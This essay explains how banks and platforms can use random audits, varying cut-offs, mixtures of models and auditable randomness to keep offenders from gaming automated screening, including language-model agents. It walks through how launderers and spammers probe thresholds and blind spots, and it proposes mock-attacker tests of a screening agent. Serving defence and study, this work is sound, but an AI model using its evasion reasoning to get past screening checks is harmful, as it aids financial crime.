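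In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints. There is no comparable count from before, and by then the police also had money for more checkpoints and were moving them during the day. Nobody can count the attacks that ARMOR deterred. Taylor and colleagues considered switching the system on and off to measure its effect, but called this "at best impractical and at worst unethical".

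The US Coast Guard has used a similar system, PROTECT, in the port of Boston since April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, describe how it allows for attackers who make mistakes. If G is what an attacker expects to gain from a target, the chance that he chooses target i is

e^(λGᵢ) / (sum of e^(λG) over all targets)

At λ = 0 the attacker picks a target at random, and at very high values he almost always picks the best one. The Coast Guard's version sets λ to 1.5, so an attacker facing gains of 1 and 2 chooses the better target 82% of the time. A schedule designed for such an attacker loses less when crews miss some of their patrols.

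Before PROTECT, Boston's patrols were concentrated on one day of the week and nearly absent on another, a gap that closed afterwards. A team of mock attackers judged that deterrence had improved, and crews began to report illicit activity where none had been documented before. However, the crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, so the schedule may not be the only cause of these improvements.

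Milind Tambe, who worked on both systems, describes a stricter comparison in MIRI's *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications* (2014). Human planners and a program each scheduled 90 officers on the Los Angeles metro, and outside evaluators rated the patrols without knowing which were planned by people and which by the program. The ratings couldn't show what criminals would do. Fare dodgers, however, are common enough to be counted, and in a 21-day trial on the same trains, game-based schedules did significantly better than random ones that officers adjusted on the spot.

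All these systems randomize only where officers look, not how they respond when they find something such as a loaded gun.

### Sending some low-risk cases for a closer look

The nearest equivalent for a bank is to let the agent make its recommendations, then escalate a random selection of the cases it recommends closing. This lets the bank see what its agent misses, and enough random re-review can also deter launderers.

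In the inspection game, an offender who stood to gain 10 or lose 30 gave up once the chance of inspection passed 25%. If inspection detects only 60% of launderers, the bank has to inspect about 42% of cases to create the same risk of being caught. A large bank that closes 100,000 alerts a month would need about 42,000 inspections a month, which would cost roughly $1.25 million at $30 each.

Weighting the odds, as ARMOR does, greatly reduces the number of checks needed. Suppose that only 2,000 of the closures involve enough money to bring a launderer 10, and the others would bring him 0.5. The small cases need a check rate of only 2.7%, so the bank can deter laundering in both kinds of case with about 3,500 checks. Splitting a large sum into 20 small ones wouldn't help the launderer, because he can only break even on each.

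This works only if launderers know about the checks and actually lose 30 when they are caught. A gang that pays a student $200 to open the account loses much less, so stopping it may take far more checks.

### Varying the cut-off

When an agent escalates cases whose risk score passes a fixed cut-off, offenders gather just below it. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, show that a defender facing an adaptive attacker should choose at random among several cut-offs. These should apply to how much the attacker would gain, and the chance of choosing each one should mostly follow the extra gain at that point.

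For example, suppose a launderer can deposit between $1,000 and $5,000 a week. He keeps the money either way, but an escalation costs him $10,000 in future business. The bank could use a fixed cut-off of $3,000. Or it could draw a cut-off for each customer every week, with a 10% chance each of $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, and a 60% chance of escalating none of these deposits:

| Deposit | Chance of escalation, fixed cut-off | Launderer's average result | Chance of escalation, varying cut-off | Launderer's average result |
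|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0% | $1,000 | 0% | $1,000 |
| $2,000 | 0% | $2,000 | 10% | $1,000 |
| $3,000 | 100% | −$7,000 | 20% | $1,000 |
| $4,000 | 100% | −$6,000 | 30% | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | 100% | −$5,000 | 40% | $1,000 |

The offender deposits $2,000 every week under the fixed cut-off and never gets caught. The varying cut-off halves what he can make. It also affects fewer honest customers, because the bank escalates at most 40% of any group instead of everyone who deposits $3,000 or more.

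The example overstates how well the method works because it assumes that every escalation exposes the offender. The law also limits what a bank can vary. It can't use that week's draw as a reason to ignore a deposit it already finds suspicious, and it can't change the $10,000 reporting threshold. It can vary only the point at which it gives extra scrutiny to cases it could otherwise close.

### Drawing a different model for each case

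A bank could also keep two or more models and pick one at random for each case. Two very accurate models will agree on nearly every case, as Vorobeychik and Li pointed out, but an offender may still have to disguise a crime differently to fool each one.

Suppose getting past a bank's screening model is worth 1 to a launderer, and a disguise that fools one model costs him 0.6. If the bank uses a single model that he knows, he comes out 0.4 ahead. If the bank instead picks at random between two models that need different disguises, one disguise works half the time and he loses 0.1 on average. Preparing both disguises costs 1.2, which is more than getting through is worth. He loses either way, so he gives up, even if the bank tells him exactly which two models it uses.

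Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove that the best random mixture of rules is never worse than the best fixed rule, and work out when it is better. They tested pairs of simple decision trees on house prices, loan records and card fraud, with simulated people who disguised their data whenever the benefit outweighed the effort. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, choosing randomly between two trees raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on card fraud, 8 on loans and 15 on houses, depending on how hard it was to disguise the data. When disguise was very hard, nobody tried it, and when it was very easy, everyone could fool both trees, so mixing made no difference at either extreme. Adding a third or fourth tree helped little or not at all.

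The models in a mixture have to be accurate and hard to fool with the same trick. That may be difficult to arrange with language models. All 14 models in L1 AML Bench failed the same 24 cases, so drawing among them would not help with those cases.

A bank could instead run two models on every case and escalate whenever either flags it. This would catch more launderers, but the screening would be no less predictable. If each model independently misses 30% of launderers, only 9% get past both. But if each also wrongly escalates 10% of innocent customers, the pair escalates up to 20% of them, and the bank pays for two reviews of every file.

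An agent's own inconsistency isn't a good substitute for any of these draws, because it mostly affects doubtful cases.

### Changing the rules at odd times

If a bank updates its agent often enough, an offender won't have time to profit from what he has learned. How often the bank updates the agent matters more than whether it does so at irregular intervals.

Suppose an offender needs ten days to find a blind spot. If the bank updates its agent every 30 days, he can start just after an update and use the blind spot for 20 days. If the bank instead has a one-in-30 chance of updating each day, he has a 71% chance of finishing his search before the next update, and then about 30 days on average to use the blind spot. His average across all searches, including those an update interrupts, is about 21 days of use, slightly more than under the fixed schedule.

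The irregular schedule still has one advantage. An offender facing a fixed schedule knows when to stop, but without one he finds out that the agent has changed when his disguise fails, which in a bank may mean an arrest.

Frequent updates cost money because each new version needs testing, and a hurried change can open a new gap. The update also has to affect the blind spot. If the new model applies as little scrutiny to restaurants as the old one did, the bank has paid for testing without gaining any protection.

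### Answering late, or not at all

Banks already hide most of their decisions about deposits from offenders. A social network could get part of this advantage by removing spam accounts once a week. A spammer would then get feedback once a week instead of dozens of times a day, and couldn't easily tell which posts had given him away.

The delay leaves spam up for three or four days on average. A platform can accept that for dull adverts but not for a fake investment site. A shop can't wait a week to find out whether a card payment has gone through.

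Some platforms hide a post from everyone except its author. This stops the harm at once, and the author may not notice for a while. But a spammer with a second account can check whether his posts are visible, so the people most likely to be fooled are ordinary users who broke a rule by accident and never learn why nobody answers them.

### Looking where disguise is expensive

Each method so far hides something from the offender. A bank can also rely on evidence that he can't easily change, even if he knows exactly what the bank looks at.

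The pattern of payments between accounts is a good signal to screen on, because a launderer needs more accounts, more people or more time to change it. The money passes through several banks, so no single bank sees the whole pattern, but the operator of a payment system does. *Project Hertha*, run jointly by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested how much this wider view would help.

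The project simulated 1.8 million personal accounts at eight banks, with 308 million transactions over a year. Experts designed 2,000 laundering schemes of ten kinds, such as collecting money from many accounts into one or sending it round in a circle. The operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a code for each account. Its model gave every account a risk score, which the banks could use in their own models. Each method flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts:

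| | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks with the operator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New kinds of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All illicit accounts | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Working together, the banks found 12% more illicit accounts than they did alone, and 26% more in new kinds of scheme. The gain was largest for schemes that spread across many accounts and banks, and much smaller for schemes that used few accounts and a lot of cash.

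That is a modest improvement, and the BIS Innovation Hub describes the method as a supplement to the banks' own work. The models hadn't trained on the new kinds of scheme, but nobody designed those schemes to beat the operator's model. The test therefore shows how well the method handles unfamiliar schemes, but not how well it handles an opponent who adapts to it. It also didn't measure how much it would cost a launderer to change his pattern. The simulation had no business accounts, so we can't learn anything about restaurants from it.

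The method also needs good labels. Models trained on labeled past cases found 39% of illicit accounts using the operator's data, while models that only looked for anomalies found 6%. The banks would therefore have to keep telling the operator how their investigations ended, and both sides would have to protect customers' privacy and avoid alerting suspects.

### Is it fair to leave anything to chance?

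A screener that uses random numbers might treat two restaurants with identical accounts differently. When the random number decides the outcome, this breaches the principle that like cases should be treated alike. If a bank tossed a coin and closed one restaurant's account but kept the other's open, the first restaurant would have good reason to complain.

Randomly choosing whom to examine is easier to defend than randomly choosing which model decides. Both restaurants face the same chance of a closer look, and the outcome depends on what the bank finds. Tax offices and customs officers have long worked this way. With Geary and Gouk's mixtures, if the randomly drawn model makes the final decision, an honest applicant may lose a loan that the other model would have approved. They reply that a fixed rule can also do harm, because its bar is often set so high to resist gaming that it rejects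 honest people who can't or won't dress up their data. Braverman and Garg also study how chance or noise might reduce the unequal effects of gaming on different groups.

An examination can still turn into a punishment. If a bank closes the account of anyone it has investigated twice, a customer can lose his account through bad luck. A bank that weights its selection so that it checks cash businesses ten times as often as others may also, in practice, be checking immigrants more often. It should compare how often it checks different groups and be able to justify any gap.

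Innocent customers will bear nearly all the random checks. If the large bank checks 1% of the 100,000 alerts it closes each month, it will look into about 1,000 customers a month and can expect one of them to be a launderer about once every five months. A shop that sets off one harmless alert a month has an 11% chance of at least one random check in a year. The bank can make the checks fairly painless by reviewing the file first and contacting the customer only if something looks wrong. Customers still lose some privacy, and they can't weigh that loss against any benefit if they never hear of the check.

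### A coin toss that an auditor can repeat

Auditors want to be able to reconstruct a decision, and "the computer picked it at random" is a poor explanation. But a bank can make a random draw both unpredictable beforehand and checkable afterwards:

1. Each morning, a program generates a secret key. The bank gives its auditor a digital fingerprint of the key, which doesn't reveal the key but would expose any later change to it.
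2. When the agent recommends closing an alert, the program combines the key with the alert's number and turns the result into a value between 0 and 1.
3. If the escalation rate for that type of case is 5% and the value is 0.031, the alert goes to a person. If the value is 0.62, it doesn't.
4. The log records the alert, the agent's version and reasons, the escalation rate, the value and the result.

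With the key, the auditor can repeat every draw and confirm that nobody removed a friend's file. This helps with Pollrich's objection that outsiders can barely tell whether an inspector is following a random policy. Geary and Gouk also accept that a mixture is credible only if the institution samples as it promised, which may require audited or publicly verifiable randomness.

The key is the weak point, because an employee who could read it could sell a list of the alerts that would escape a check. TD Bank employees have already taken bribes to open accounts. A bank should therefore keep the key away from the people who handle cases. It should also number each alert only after it arises, so that nobody can choose a number that would escape a check.

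The random draw is easier to repeat than the agent's decision, because a language model may give a different answer when it reads the same file again. An auditor who wants to understand that decision needs the agent's original evidence and reasons, whether or not the bank uses randomness.

### What supervisors ask for

On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced their guidance on models, including a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers testing before first use, monitoring afterwards, checks on models from outside suppliers, and the combined risk when several models depend on the same data or assumptions. That combined risk could include blind spots the models share.

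But a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing fast, so banks have to decide for themselves which controls such systems need. Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't binding, and it is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. First National Bank of Omaha is only just above that threshold. The guidance therefore wouldn't stop a bank from adding a random draw to its agent, but it offers little help in designing one. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin released with the guidance, the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including agents.

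Banks are still responsible for the results. Regulators can act against unsafe practices or violations of the law, as they did when Community Federal Savings Bank's automated triage closed alerts that needed review.

Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, wants banks to recalibrate their models continuously as threats change, watch for drift and bias in real time, and be able to explain the models to supervisors and internal auditors. The first and last aims conflict slightly, because each recalibration produces a new model to explain.

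The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties, including automatic logs, human oversight and resistance to manipulation, on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes judging people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, and it doesn't mention banks' screening for money laundering. These duties therefore probably don't apply to most screening agents, unless a bank also uses them to decide who gets a loan. But the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, requires meaningful human involvement when an automated system leads a bank to refuse a customer or change how closely it checks one. If a bank uses random draws to trigger extra checks on customers, it may therefore need a person to approve those checks.

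### Two opposite rules about telling people

A suspected money launderer has less legal right to an explanation than a suspected spammer. American law forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a suspicious activity report, and in Britain tipping off a suspect can lead to prison. But the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes or hides a post to tell the user which law or rule the post broke, what facts the decision relied on, whether automated tools played a part and how to appeal.

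A launderer therefore learns little from the bank, while a platform has to tell users in writing which rule they broke. It needn't reveal the model's score or cut-off, so a seller of fake handbags learns that the advert broke the rule against counterfeits but not which detail gave it away. The duty also doesn't cover deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, which includes much of what spammers post. Hiding other posts without telling their authors would generally break the law.

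Random checks can help a bank avoid tipping off a suspect. If a bank questions only customers it suspects, anyone it questions can infer that he is a suspect. Suppose it instead questions 100 customers a month because of suspicion and another 400 at random. A launderer who gets a call can then infer only a one-in-five chance that he is a suspect. The drawback is that the bank also calls 400 people a month who have probably done nothing wrong.

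### Should the rules be secret?

Defenders of secrecy argue that publishing a rule shows people how to get around it. The sharp break in Colombia's poverty scores after officials received the formula supports this argument, as does the way fraudsters adapt to published limits.

One argument against relying on secrecy is that it doesn't last. Geary and Gouk tested this on the card-fraud data by letting simulated offenders share what happened to them. At first, a hidden fixed rule did at least as well as the best published mixture. After the offenders had shared about 100 results, 5% of which were false, the hidden rule did worse than the mixture, which kept its accuracy because the offenders had nothing left to discover about it.

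Those offenders started with a list of the rules the institution might be using, and the institution never changed its rule. Real offenders have no such list, so they would probably need more than 100 results. The finding is still a serious warning for a social network, where spammers can collect 100 results in a morning. A bank could keep its rule secret for years, because each result is much harder for an offender to get.

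Critics also argue that secrecy protects bad rules from people who would object to them. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argued in 2014 that people scored by automated systems should be able to challenge the results, which is difficult without knowing how the system works. TD Bank is an example of the danger, because launderers exploited its weak controls despite the secrecy, which mostly hid the problem from everyone else.

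Banks therefore have a much stronger reason to hide their rules from customers than from examiners, who have no reason to launder money and can test whether the rules work. Banks could also tell the public more than they do. ARMOR appeared on television and in national newspapers, and this publicity did not harm the police's work because the design already assumed that attackers knew the odds. A bank could announce that it examines some low-risk cases at random, and roughly how many, without revealing which ones it will pick.

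Some rules would stop working if they were published, such as a list of phrases that a particular gang uses. A bank can find out how much it depends on keeping such rules secret by copying the Coast Guard's use of mock attackers. It would give one group of testers the agent's full instructions and another group none, ask both to write cases that the agent will close, and compare how many of each group's cases it closes.
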